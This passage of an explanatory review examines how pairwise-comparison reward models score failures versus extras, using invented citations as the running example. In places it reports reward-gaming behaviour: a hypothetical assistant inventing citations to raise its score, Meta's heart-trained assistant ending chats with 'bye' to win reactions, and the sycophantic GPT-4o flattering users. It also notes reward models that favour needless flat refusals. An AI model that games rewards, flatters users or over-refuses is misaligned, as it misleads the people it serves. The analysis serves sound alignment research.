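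### Failure and excellence on the same attribute

None of these studies experimentally varied both failure and excellence on the same attribute of an assistant's answers. A test of loss aversion must compare disappointing people with pleasantly surprising them by the same amount. In a 2021 study that Zheng and colleagues cite, Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney found that violating people's expectations of a conversational AI affected their evaluations more than fulfilling those expectations did. But fulfilling an expectation leaves people at their reference level, so it should have little effect even on someone who weighs gains and losses equally.

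For the literature summary, researchers could give students three versions that differ only in their citations. The first cites nine real papers and an invented one, the second cites ten real papers, and the third cites the same ten and quotes the passage that supports each claim. Students would have to know about the invented paper, and the rating scale would need a marked neutral point with plenty of room above it. If the invented paper lowered satisfaction but the quoted passages didn't raise it, reliable citations would look like a must-be attribute. If both had large effects, reliable citations would look like a performance attribute, no matter how angry the invented paper made students. Adding good insight to all three versions would also show how much of the lost satisfaction it could restore, and so whether students treat an invented paper as a veto.

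## What pairwise comparisons can and cannot reveal

Most reward models are trained only on which of two answers people chose, which gives them less information than satisfaction ratings would. Whether they can capture must-be attributes, delights and vetoes depends on which scores a neural network can assign and on how well the right scores can be inferred from people's choices. Most of the problems come from the inference, since the Bradley-Terry formula restricts the scores very little.

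### Bent curves and near-vetoes

Suppose a student follows a veto rule and finds all summaries with invented citations equally worthless. Among summaries with real citations, the student chooses the insightful one over the plain one 88% of the time. These scores reproduce that behavior almost perfectly:

| | Plain | Insightful |
|---|---|---|
| Real citations | 0 | 2 |
| Invented citations | −10 | −10 |

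Under the formula, the student would choose an insightful summary with invented citations over a plain one with real citations about once in 22,000 comparisons. With a strict veto, the student would never choose the invented citations. That would require an infinite gap, but nobody would notice the difference in practice.

A score that adds fixed points for each attribute can't produce this table, because insight is worth 2 points in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. Giving citations a weight of 10 could make them decisive, but the score would still add points for insight in summaries the student considers worthless.

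If a reward model adds the same number of points for each real paper a summary cites, it can't make the tenth paper count more than the ninth. Suppose people choose a summary with ten real papers over one with nine 95% of the time, but choose nine over eight only 60% of the time. To match those rates, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a score gap of 2.9 between ten and nine papers and 0.4 between nine and eight, but the sum makes the two gaps equal.

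Some Bradley-Terry models use weighted sums of this kind, as Fang and colleagues explain, but reward models for assistants don't. They are neural networks, which can represent a reward that drops steeply at the first invented paper, or one that rises with insight only when the citations are real. So a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have to trade every attribute against every other at a fixed rate, contrary to the objection.

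### The missing zero

The choices don't reveal the neutral point, because the zero of the scores is arbitrary. It is even arbitrary for each prompt separately. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Consider an attribute that an answer either has or lacks:

| Attribute | Score if present | Score if absent | Gap | Choose the answer that has it |
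|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must-be | 0 | −2 | 2 | 88% |
| Performance | 1 | −1 | 2 | 88% |
| Delight | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The three rows make the same prediction for every possible comparison, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Statisticians usually fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores add up to zero or giving one competitor a score of zero. A trained reward model outputs a definite number for each answer, but where its zero falls depends on the network's starting weights and the details of training.

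This affects the four claims about asymmetry differently. Pairwise comparisons can't test the mildest claim at all, because it is about where the neutral point falls. They can test curvature, which depends on comparing two gaps, such as the 2.9 and 0.4 above, because the constant cancels from both. They can only partly test loss aversion. Comparisons could show that people's scores fall more steeply below a certain level than they rise above it, but not that this level is the neutral point, which it must be for the steep part to count as a loss.

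### When the zero matters

In ordinary training, the missing zero does no harm. Developers usually base the penalty for drifting from the original assistant on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the known solution for training with this penalty. The best assistant produces each answer with a probability proportional to

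(original probability) × exp(r / β)

where r is the answer's score and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the original assistant cites only real papers in 60% of its summaries, and β is 1. With the must-be scores, the two kinds of summary get weights of 0.6 × exp(0) = 0.6 and 0.4 × exp(−2) = 0.054, so 92% of the new assistant's summaries cite only real papers. With the delight scores, the weights are 0.6 × exp(2) = 4.43 and 0.4 × exp(0) = 0.4, and the share is again 92%.

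Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, has the same property. The constants also cancel when an assistant gets better at one prompt and worse at another, because the change in total reward depends only on the gaps between rewards for responses to the same prompt. Training algorithms only approximate the ideal solution, and a large constant can make their updates noisier, so developers usually subtract an average score.

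A reward's zero point matters when a score is compared with something outside the set of answers to one prompt. The clearest case is deciding whether to answer at all. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, analyzes a scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1 for answering, so it should answer only if p is above 50%. Adding half a point to correct and wrong answers, but not to abstaining, raises the expected reward to 2p − 0.5 and lowers the threshold to 25%. Subtracting half a point instead raises the threshold to 75%. Comparisons between correct and wrong answers would be the same in all three cases.

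This problem goes away if abstaining is a written answer, such as "I couldn't find enough reliable papers", that annotators have compared with other answers. The reward model then scores it on the same scale as the other answers.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies models that can give up partway through an answer. In theory, a model should stop when the reward it can still expect falls below the value of giving up. In practice, the method estimates that reward and sets the threshold so that the model gives up on a chosen share of prompts. This works without knowing where zero is on the reward scale, but applying it to Bradley-Terry scores would still mean comparing scores across prompts. If the best available summary scores 3 and the best dinner recipe scores 5, the recipe isn't necessarily the better answer, because the two prompts' scores may include different constants.

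Combining reward models can raise the same problem. Suppose one model scores helpfulness and another scores safety. Answer A gets 1 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and answer B gets 4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. Adding the scores avoids the problem because the constants cancel, as before. But a developer who wants either score to act as a veto might use the lower one, which is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. Subtracting 3 from every safety score changes none of the safety model's predictions, but the lower scores become 0 for A and −1 for B, so A wins. Any rule that treats failures differently from extras therefore requires a threshold for failure.

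### "No answer" as an option

Annotators can supply a zero if they may also choose to have no answer at all. Economists call this an outside option, and *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds it into a reward model. An answer's score becomes the log-odds of choosing that answer over nothing. A positive score means that the answer is acceptable, and adding a constant is no longer harmless, because it would change how often people choose nothing. The three kinds of attribute now lead to different predictions:

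| Attribute | Choose an answer that has it over no answer | Choose an answer that lacks it over no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must-be | 50% | 12% |
| Performance | 73% | 27% |
| Delight | 88% | 50% |

Adding "no answer" as a third option also makes some otherwise uninformative pairs useful. In an ordinary comparison, people split 50–50 whether both answers lack a must-be attribute or both lack a delight. With three options, the standard extension of the formula makes each option's chance of being chosen proportional to the exponential of its score. It predicts that people choose "no answer" 79% of the time when both answers lack the must-be attribute and 33% of the time when both lack the delight.

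The 33% figure is less reliable than the table, because the extension assumes that a new option takes choices from the others in proportion to their shares. Fang and colleagues mention the standard objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. If two neutral summaries are nearly identical, adding the second should barely reduce the share for "no answer", which should stay close to 50%. Asking about one answer at a time avoids this problem.

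A response that is only as good as no response also may not be neutral. A student with a deadline tomorrow may be annoyed by a summary with one invented paper and still prefer it to no summary, so for that student the new zero lies below the neutral point. Someone who could easily find a good review article elsewhere may turn down an adequate summary. The outside option therefore gives the scores a meaningful zero, but what that zero means depends on the person's alternatives.

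Some datasets already contain a partial version of this option. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, let annotators indicate that neither response is valid. This label is reserved for "egregious issues", when both answers deserve a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2, so it marks a level well below neutral. Because it applies only when both answers are bad, it also doesn't show whether the losing answer was acceptable in other pairs.

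The wording of such an option matters too. *DPO Unchained* (2025) points out that people may decline to choose because two answers are hard to compare, even though neither is bad. A button labeled "can't decide" would mix those cases with rejections of both answers.

### Why severe failures look alike

Very bad failures are hard to tell apart, even with a known zero. If one answer scores far above another, almost everyone chooses the higher-scoring one, and the rare exceptions are the only evidence of how large the gap is. The table shows how often people would choose the lower-scoring answer (an upset) and how precisely 1,000 comparisons would measure each gap.

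| True gap | Upsets per 1,000 comparisons | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 119 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

With a gap of 8, there is a 72% chance that the lower-scored option never wins in 1,000 comparisons. The estimated gap would then be infinite, because a larger gap always fits a perfect record better. It would take about 100,000 comparisons to measure a gap of 6 as precisely as 1,000 comparisons measure a gap of 0.

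Careless annotators make this worse. If annotators click the wrong answer 1% of the time, the upset rates for gaps of 6 and 8 become 1.24% and 1.03%. A model that doesn't allow for wrong clicks would estimate the gaps as 4.4 and 4.6, so a difference of 2 points shrinks to 0.2. The same model would estimate even a strict veto as a gap of 4.6.

This matters because insight worth 7 points can make up for a deduction of 6 but not for a deduction of 8.

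Pairs that put a failure against a real strength are much more informative. If insight adds 4 points, an insightful summary with invented citations scores 2 points below a plain honest one when the deduction for inventing citations is 6, and 4 points below when it is 8. People would choose the insightful summary 119 times in 1,000 in the first case and 18 times in the second, a difference that is easy to detect. Such pairs are also the best test for a veto. If people choose the summary with invented citations no more often as its insight improves, they are probably not trading insight against invented citations.

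### Attributes that never vary

Suppose the score is a sum, with weight w for real citations and v for insight, and every summary that annotators see has real citations. If only the first summary in a pair is insightful, their scores differ by (w + v) − w = v. Because w cancels, the data fit equally well whether real citations are worth 0 points or 50. A more flexible score doesn't help, because the annotators never judged a summary with invented citations.

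*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states this in general terms. A dataset defines preferences only for the pairs of answers it compares. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model is flexible enough, ideal training recovers the right choice probabilities for those pairs. For other pairs, the reward model has to extrapolate.

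Pairwise comparisons are especially poor at measuring how much must-be attributes matter, because a good assistant usually has them and so few pairs differ in them. If 1% of summaries contain invented papers and half are insightful, then among 10,000 random pairs only 198 differ in whether the citations are real, while 5,000 differ in insight. With a reward gap of 6, the summary with invented papers would win about 0.5 of those 198 comparisons on average. The data would show that people dislike invented papers but give almost no indication of how much.

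The gap in the data can become a problem when training changes the assistant. Suppose annotators compared only summaries from an assistant that never invented papers. Training might then produce a version that invents citations because more citations raise its score, and nothing in the data would have taught the reward model to score invented ones lower. The penalty for drifting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

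Developers can deliberately include bad answers, but the ones they choose determine what the reward model learns. Zhao notes in a monograph that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse distinctions, such as format, and miss subtle ones, such as truthfulness. For the literature summary, the useful bad answers would be otherwise good summaries that include one plausible but invented paper.

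### Consistent choices and important ones

The formula infers how much better an answer is from how consistently people choose it, but people can consistently choose an answer that is only slightly better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of an obvious spelling error and a piece of dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the formula gives both corrections about the same value.

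The order can even be reversed if the more serious flaw is harder to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with a simple equation:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × true difference

The default is a tendency unrelated to quality, such as picking the longer answer. The true difference is how much better A would seem after careful thought, and attention measures how much of that difference affects the choice.

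Suppose there is no default. A typo makes a true difference of 0.1, but it is so easy to spot that attention is 50, which gives log-odds of 5. An invented paper makes a true difference of 6, but few annotators look up references, so attention is 0.05 and the log-odds are 0.3. People choose the summary without the typo 99% of the time and the one without the invented paper 57% of the time. The reward model learns to deduct 5 points for a typo and 0.3 for an invented paper.

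Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those where the difference is hidden. Choices can't separate the two without further assumptions. A true difference of 0.3 with an attention of 1 also gives 57%. More data of the same kind would make the 57% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which kind of difficulty produced it.

Evidence from a simpler task suggests that a choice reveals little about the size of a difference. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People's sensitivity to the same difference also varied by a factor of six. Unlike a choice between two writing styles, this task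 has right answers. Repeated choices would reveal more than a single choice, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that many preference datasets contain only one choice for each pair of answers.

The size of a gap can also depend on how developers built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula always fits if the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more often it appears among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones.

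Suppose invented papers appear in 0.5% of the preferred summaries, and a developer puts them in 50% of the rejected ones. Summaries with real citations then score ln(0.995/0.5), or 0.7, and those with invented ones score ln(0.005/0.5), or −4.6, a gap of 5.3. If the developer puts invented papers in 90% of the rejected summaries instead, the gap rises to 7.5, even though nobody's opinion of invented papers has changed.

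Misjudging importance does the most damage when an assistant has to choose one way of working for many prompts. Imagine that a quick way of writing summaries gives people 0.1 units more satisfaction than a careful one on nine prompts out of ten. On the tenth, the quick summary includes an invented paper and gives them 5 units less. The quick method wins 90% of the comparisons, but the careful one is better by an average of 0.41 units per prompt. An assistant that can't tell in advance which prompts will go wrong should use the careful method, but choosing by the number of wins would select the quick one.

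Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited comparisons and no annotator errors, any training method that uses only comparisons can end up far from the best assistant. In the worst case, the best achievable average satisfaction exceeds what the method achieves by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. Typical losses could be much smaller.

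They also ran a small test with 50 reasoning questions, each paired with two correct answers, one of which backtracked to check or correct itself. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator, and it chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, backtracking had no visible benefit, and the test couldn't show how often it prevents an error. Human annotators might also choose differently.

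Real annotators do make mistakes, and these can be informative if people choose less consistently when a difference matters less to them. Zhao and colleagues accept that the formula can recover importance from consistency when the relationship between the two has exactly the form it assumes. They doubt that it does in practice, and they show that the problem returns when the relationship is slightly different. The medical example gives a more intuitive reason for doubt, because the typo and the dangerous advice are both so obvious that people hardly ever make mistakes about either.

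Whitfill and Slocum tested the link by asking five annotators how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on the amounts predicted amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices. Some of that advantage is to be expected, since only the first model had seen dollar amounts. The result fits the view that score gaps are a poor measure of importance, but it doesn't show how poor a measure they are.

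### Divided populations

The standard formula treats all annotators as one person. Suppose half of them check references and choose the summary with real citations 99% of the time, while the other half don't care and choose it 50% of the time. Together they choose it 74.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.07. The true gaps are 4.6 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 2.3, more than twice the estimate. The formula underestimates the average because choice rates level off near 100%, so the first half can't raise the total above 75% however strong their preference is.

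A population in which everyone mildly prefers real citations and chooses them 74.5% of the time would produce the same data. Real citations may be a must-be attribute for half the users in the first population, but the pooled result doesn't show this. The Kano surveys suggest that such divisions among users are common.

Pooling can also change which answer training favors. Suppose every annotator values insight at 2 points, and invented citations subtract 2.3 points on average. A plain honest summary should then beat an insightful one with invented citations. But a reward model that learned the two effects from separate comparisons would add 2 points for insight and deduct only 1.07 for invented citations, so it would predict that people choose the insightful summary 72% of the time. If annotators compared the two summaries directly, they would choose the insightful one only 48% of the time,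 with the first group choosing it 7% of the time and the second 88%.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a reward model trained on pooled choices as representing a "mythical user" who may resemble nobody. In one of the paper's constructions, a small minority strongly prefers one answer and everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives. Suppose, for example, that 11% of users value that answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 89% value it at 0 and all others at 0.05. If users pick the answer they value more 99.3% of the time when the difference is 1, and less reliably when it is smaller, their pooled choices split about evenly between every pair of answers. The minority's favorite nevertheless has an average value of 0.11, compared with 0.04 for each of the others.

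If each user contributes only one comparison, no method can detect this, because the data consist of coin flips. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, but standard training can do much worse. In the worst case, the ratio between the best possible average value and the one achieved grows exponentially with how consistently people choose, if the assistant must stay close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the assistant that performs best in head-to-head comparisons with any rival, never does worse than the unavoidable loss.

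Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that people would have to rank at least three answers to reveal them. A dataset that records who made each choice could still show whether the same people always reject invented citations.

### Cyclic preferences

People's choices can also violate the formula by going in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Must-be attributes could cause this if readers overlook small failures. Suppose summary A cites ten real papers but offers little insight. Summary B cites one invented paper and offers more insight, and summary C cites two invented papers and offers even more. Readers who ignore a difference of one invented paper but not of two will choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

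If each of these choices occurs 70% of the time, the formula requires each summary to score 0.85 higher than the one it beats. No three scores can satisfy this, because the differences between them must add up to zero around the circle. The formula fits best when all three summaries have the same score, which gives a prediction of 50% for each pair.

Cycles are a different failure from the ones above. They are visible in the data, but no set of scores fits them. The must-be and delight scores fit the formula perfectly, but we can't tell them apart from the data. Nash learning can handle cycles because it doesn't need scores, but it uses the same comparisons, so it doesn't recover the neutral point either.

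The formula can also fail when the majority choices don't form a circle. In an example by Xing, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. A wins both comparisons, but B's large win over C raises B's score enough that the fitted model ranks B above A. This could happen if C had a flaw that was obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A.

Real data contain inconsistencies of this kind, though they seem to be small. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, so no set of scores could represent it. Random noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The evidence was weaker when ties counted as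 half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

These scores rate whole models rather than single answers, and the votes come from many people and prompts. Combining them can create such inconsistencies even when each person's votes fit the formula, as the 72% prediction and the 48% result for the two summaries show.

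## How trained reward models score failures and extras

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula can in principle treat citing an invented paper as a near-veto and insight as a bonus, but only tests can show whether real models do. Researchers have checked how reward models score single words, polished answers that contain errors, and refusals. Two companies have also described what happened when they trained assistants on users' reactions. Most of the faults found seem to come from the data or the raters, not the formula.

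### Good and bad words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary of at least 128,000 as an answer. They then used word lists that record emotional value to compare how steeply the scores rose with emotional value among negative words and among positive ones. They repeated the test with two other prompts.

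| The prompt asks for | Scores are more sensitive among | Models that show this |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing ever | Positive words | 8 of 10 |
| The best thing ever | Positive words | 9 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | Negative words | 5 of 10 |

In each case, scores differ more among words that fit the question than among words that don't. This looks more like Kano's delight curve than his must-be curve. Pairwise training could produce this pattern, because very bad answers lose nearly every comparison and so look alike.

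The reversal for "worst" is the weakest result, since it holds on average but in only half of the models. Eight of the ten models also come from three developers, so they are not ten independent tests. A word's emotional value also differs from its quality as an answer, since someone who asks for the greatest thing ever might be equally satisfied with "love" and "freedom".

Christian and colleagues suggest that developers contribute to the problem by always asking annotators which response is better and never which is worse. This could make reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful answers. The study varied the prompt that the reward models scored, not the question that annotators answered, so it didn't test this idea. With only two answers, picking the better one gives the formula the same information as picking the worse one, so any effect would have to come from people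 choosing differently when the question changes.

The lowest scores depend heavily on things other than the formula. Of two models from the same developer, one gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mostly to fragments of computer code. The second model also scored "homosexuals" near the very bottom. Christian and colleagues think such words appear too often in the rejected answers of the training data. A reward model can therefore learn to treat something as a severe failure even though nobody judged it to be one.

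### Polished errors and equally good answers

A more direct test is whether polish can make up for an error. *RightDiff* (2026) explains that RM-Bench, a set of test questions for reward models, checks whether they miss subtle errors and favor answers that look good. In its "hard" pairs, the wrong answer is also the more polished one. This is similar to choosing between a plain summary with real citations and an insightful one with invented papers, although polish is a lesser extra than insight.

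Some well-regarded reward models did no better than chance on these pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older 8-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork ranked the correct answer first in 49.3% of hard pairs, and an older 27-billion-parameter model did so in 42.1%. Two newer Skywork models, built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model as the first, scored 86.5% and 93.5%. Skywork still trained them on pairwise comparisons but used far more data and filtered it more carefully. So a Bradley-Terry reward model can learn that polish doesn't make up for an error.

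Must-be attributes also raise the opposite problem. Once an answer is correct, further differences may not matter, and a reward model shouldn't score answers as if they did. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a set of 102 prompts called Ties. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

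Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "indigo" 6 and 2 points, and the wrong answer "brown" 1 point. The order is right, but "indigo" is 4 points below "red" and only 1 point above "brown". If an assistant originally gave "red" and "indigo" equally often, ideal training with a drift penalty of β = 1 would make it say "red" about 55 times as often as "indigo". This shift would reduce variety without improving correctness.

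In the mid-2025 results, the reward model with the best overall score on RewardBench 2 got 81.2 out of 100 on Ties. A language model used as a judge had the highest Ties score, 90.6. Judges may have an advantage because those that rate answers on a short scale often give two answers the same score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports far lower Ties scores for much smaller standard reward models, 5.5 for one with 0.6 billion parameters and 6.1 for one with 1.7 billion. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out because it doesn't fit a setup in which a judge has to choose the single best answer.

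Malik and colleagues also trained their own Bradley-Terry reward models on two datasets, one with 270,000 comparisons and the other with 80,000. Starting from the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, their best reward models scored 62.4 on Ties with the larger set, 56.0 with the smaller one and 87.6 with both. With Llama 3.1 8B, using both sets added only about 5 points to the better of the two separate scores. All these reward models used the same formula, so it can't be the reason for the low scores.

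A high Ties score shows that a model's reward can level off once an answer is correct, as a must-be curve should. It doesn't show that the model rewards delights, because a model that gave no reward for insight could also get a perfect score.

### Refusals that users and reward models rank differently

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and a GPT-4o judge score the five response styles that people had rated in their refusal experiment. They used 45 requests that looked harmless and 440 that looked harmful. Each request came in three versions, with no stated purpose, a harmless purpose or a harmful purpose.

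Users liked partial compliance, a vague answer, best of the four kinds of refusal, but the reward models often scored it lowest. Several reward models gave direct refusals their top score when the purpose was harmful. On requests that looked harmful, two reward models scored full answers highest whatever the purpose, while the others ranked full answers lower.

The mismatch is less general than this suggests. Zheng and colleagues write that partial compliance often ranked last among refusals in every condition, but they also report that most reward models favored full and partial compliance with harmless-looking requests until the prompt stated a harmful purpose. The conflict with users is therefore clearest when the user means harm, and a developer may not want to satisfy the user in those cases.

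The users may have been wrong about partial compliance, because an annotator who noticed what the vague answer left out could reasonably prefer an honest refusal. But for a camper who wants to light a fire, a reward model that favors flat refusals would train the assistant to be annoying. Either way, the disagreement is about whose judgement should count. Because Zheng and colleagues standardized each reward model's scores, the results show how the styles rank but not whether a direct refusal lowers reward as much as it lowers satisfaction.

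### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's assistant can give a response a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts, using a million responses labeled only by whether they had received one. Each label is an absolute judgement, and training did not use the Bradley-Terry formula.

The model was good at predicting how popular a new version of the assistant would be. Across ten versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Han and colleagues warn against using the model alone, because it mainly captures positive tone, which would then get too much weight.

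They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the assistant in a live test with at least a million prompts each:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 responses | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

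The assistant became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also learned to end conversations, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. In some chats, the version with the most weight on hearts said "bye" at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The helpfulness percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness reward came from a Bradley-Terry model, whose zero is arbitrary. A 16% drop in its raw score could be large or trivial. Comparing the versions is safer, and shows that the drop was about four times as large with the higher weight.

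Hearts indicate delight but provide little information about failure, because adequate and disastrous responses get the same label if they receive no heart. Han and colleagues added extra examples with hearts, so an average response in their data had a 10% chance of having one. If the reward is the predicted chance of a heart, a terrible response can score at most 10 percentage points below average, while a lovable one can score up to 90 above. The reward therefore follows a delight curve, regardless of the shape of users' satisfaction.

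The heart model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because users seldom give refusals a heart.

Adding negative reactions would help, but Meta's data don't show that they matter more than positive ones. When the share of thumbs-downs on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 7% lower. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-ups and 8% higher for the same increase in hearts. These are only correlations, and people who click hearts may differ from people who click thumbs.

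### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback in late April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

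OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which the update had added as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and the company thinks it probably amplified the problem. Each of the changes had looked beneficial by itself.

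OpenAI described this as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the size of the thumbs data's contribution is unknown. Unlike hearts, thumbs data record failures, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can only mark down failures they notice. Someone whose bad business plan gets warm praise may click thumbs-up and discover the failure months later.

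User tests had the same weakness. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it despite warnings from some expert testers that it felt slightly off. No test before the release specifically measured sycophancy.

### How AI judges weigh gains and losses

Language models already make many of these comparisons in place of people. For example, GPT-4o made all 270,000 comparisons in the larger of the two datasets that Malik and colleagues used. If AI judges weigh failures and extras differently from people, reward models trained on their comparisons will too.

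*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked nine chat models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each prompt gave only one amount, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about 50 and large losses at about −25. People rate the two about equally in the same kind of task.

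The models rated losses more mildly than people do, and also gave them less weight when choosing between a gamble and a sure amount. Their loss aversion coefficients in these choices ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people.

Their ratings were also nearly insensitive to size. Marks and Vollberg modeled each rating as proportional to the amount raised to a power, and the estimated powers ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Even at 0.37, a loss ten times as large gets a rating only 2.3 times as bad, compared with 7.6 times at 0.88, a standard estimate from human choices. An AI judge this insensitive to size would hardly distinguish one invented paper from ten. That might suit an academic who stops trusting a summary at the first invented paper, but it would be a poor way to judge spelling mistakes.

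When two of the models rated all the amounts together in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The extra weight on gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. A judge's weighting may therefore depend on whether it rates answers one at a time or together.

This evidence about AI judges is indirect, because the models described their own supposed feelings about money rather than rating an assistant's answers for a user. The cause of the tilt toward gains is also uncertain. Training on human approval could make models more positive, but one language model without such training showed the same tilt. Marks and Vollberg suggest the tilt may come from ordinary text, in which positive words are more common than negative ones.

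### Separating the formula from the data

One way to find the source of a fault is to change the data while keeping the rest of the training similar. The Skywork and RewardBench 2 experiments did roughly this, and both showed large improvements without a new formula. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) also compares two reward models with the same architecture but different training data.

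GPT-4o rewrote the higher-scoring answer in each pair to make it worse on one attribute at a time, across 15 attributes such as clarity and harmlessness. The researchers then checked whether each rewrite scored below the other answer. On conversations about harmful requests, the two reward models' rankings of the attributes by importance were barely related (a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 means the same order). The model trained on such conversations was more sensitive to harmful content, so training data can determine what a reward model treats as a failure.

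Changing the training method while keeping the language model the same has helped less, at least on Ties. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* compares four methods on each of its two smallest models, and no score exceeds 12.5. Models this small may not have learned enough correct answers for any method to work. The heart model also shows that replacing the formula doesn't help if the signal contains too little information about failures.

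But good benchmark scores don't fully rule out problems with the formula. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can score perfectly on both without any information about the neutral point. A score of 93.5% on hard pairs also shows only that the correct answer usually scores higher, not that the gap is large enough to keep it ahead of an incorrect answer with a better extra than polish.

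### An experiment that would isolate the formula

A clean test would vary one attribute from failure to excellence and compare people's satisfaction with the reward at each level. For the literature summary, people could rate four versions on a scale with a marked neutral point. These are invented results for two reward models:

| Version of the summary | People's satisfaction | Model A's score | Model B's score |
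|---|---|---|---|
| Five of ten papers invented | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| One of ten papers invented | −2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| All ten papers real | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All real, with supporting passages quoted | 0.5 | 2.75 | 4 |

The two scales have different zeros and units, so researchers would have to shift and stretch the scores before comparing them. Doubling model A's scores and subtracting 5 reproduces people's satisfaction exactly, so model A has learned the right curve. No such adjustment works for model B, because its score rises three times as much for adding the quotations as for removing the last invented paper, while people care four times as much about removing the invented paper.

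To test whether the formula caused model B's error, researchers could train three reward models from the same language model and the same summaries. One would learn from people's pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and another from the same people's ratings. The third would learn from choices that a computer generated from those ratings by following the formula exactly.

If only the first model had the wrong curve, it would mean that people's real choices do not follow the formula. If the first and third both had it, pairwise choices would be losing information even when the formula is correct, perhaps because there are too few of them. If all three had it, the cause would more likely be the network or the choice of summaries. Telling only half the raters which papers are invented would show how much of the error comes from failures that raters overlook.

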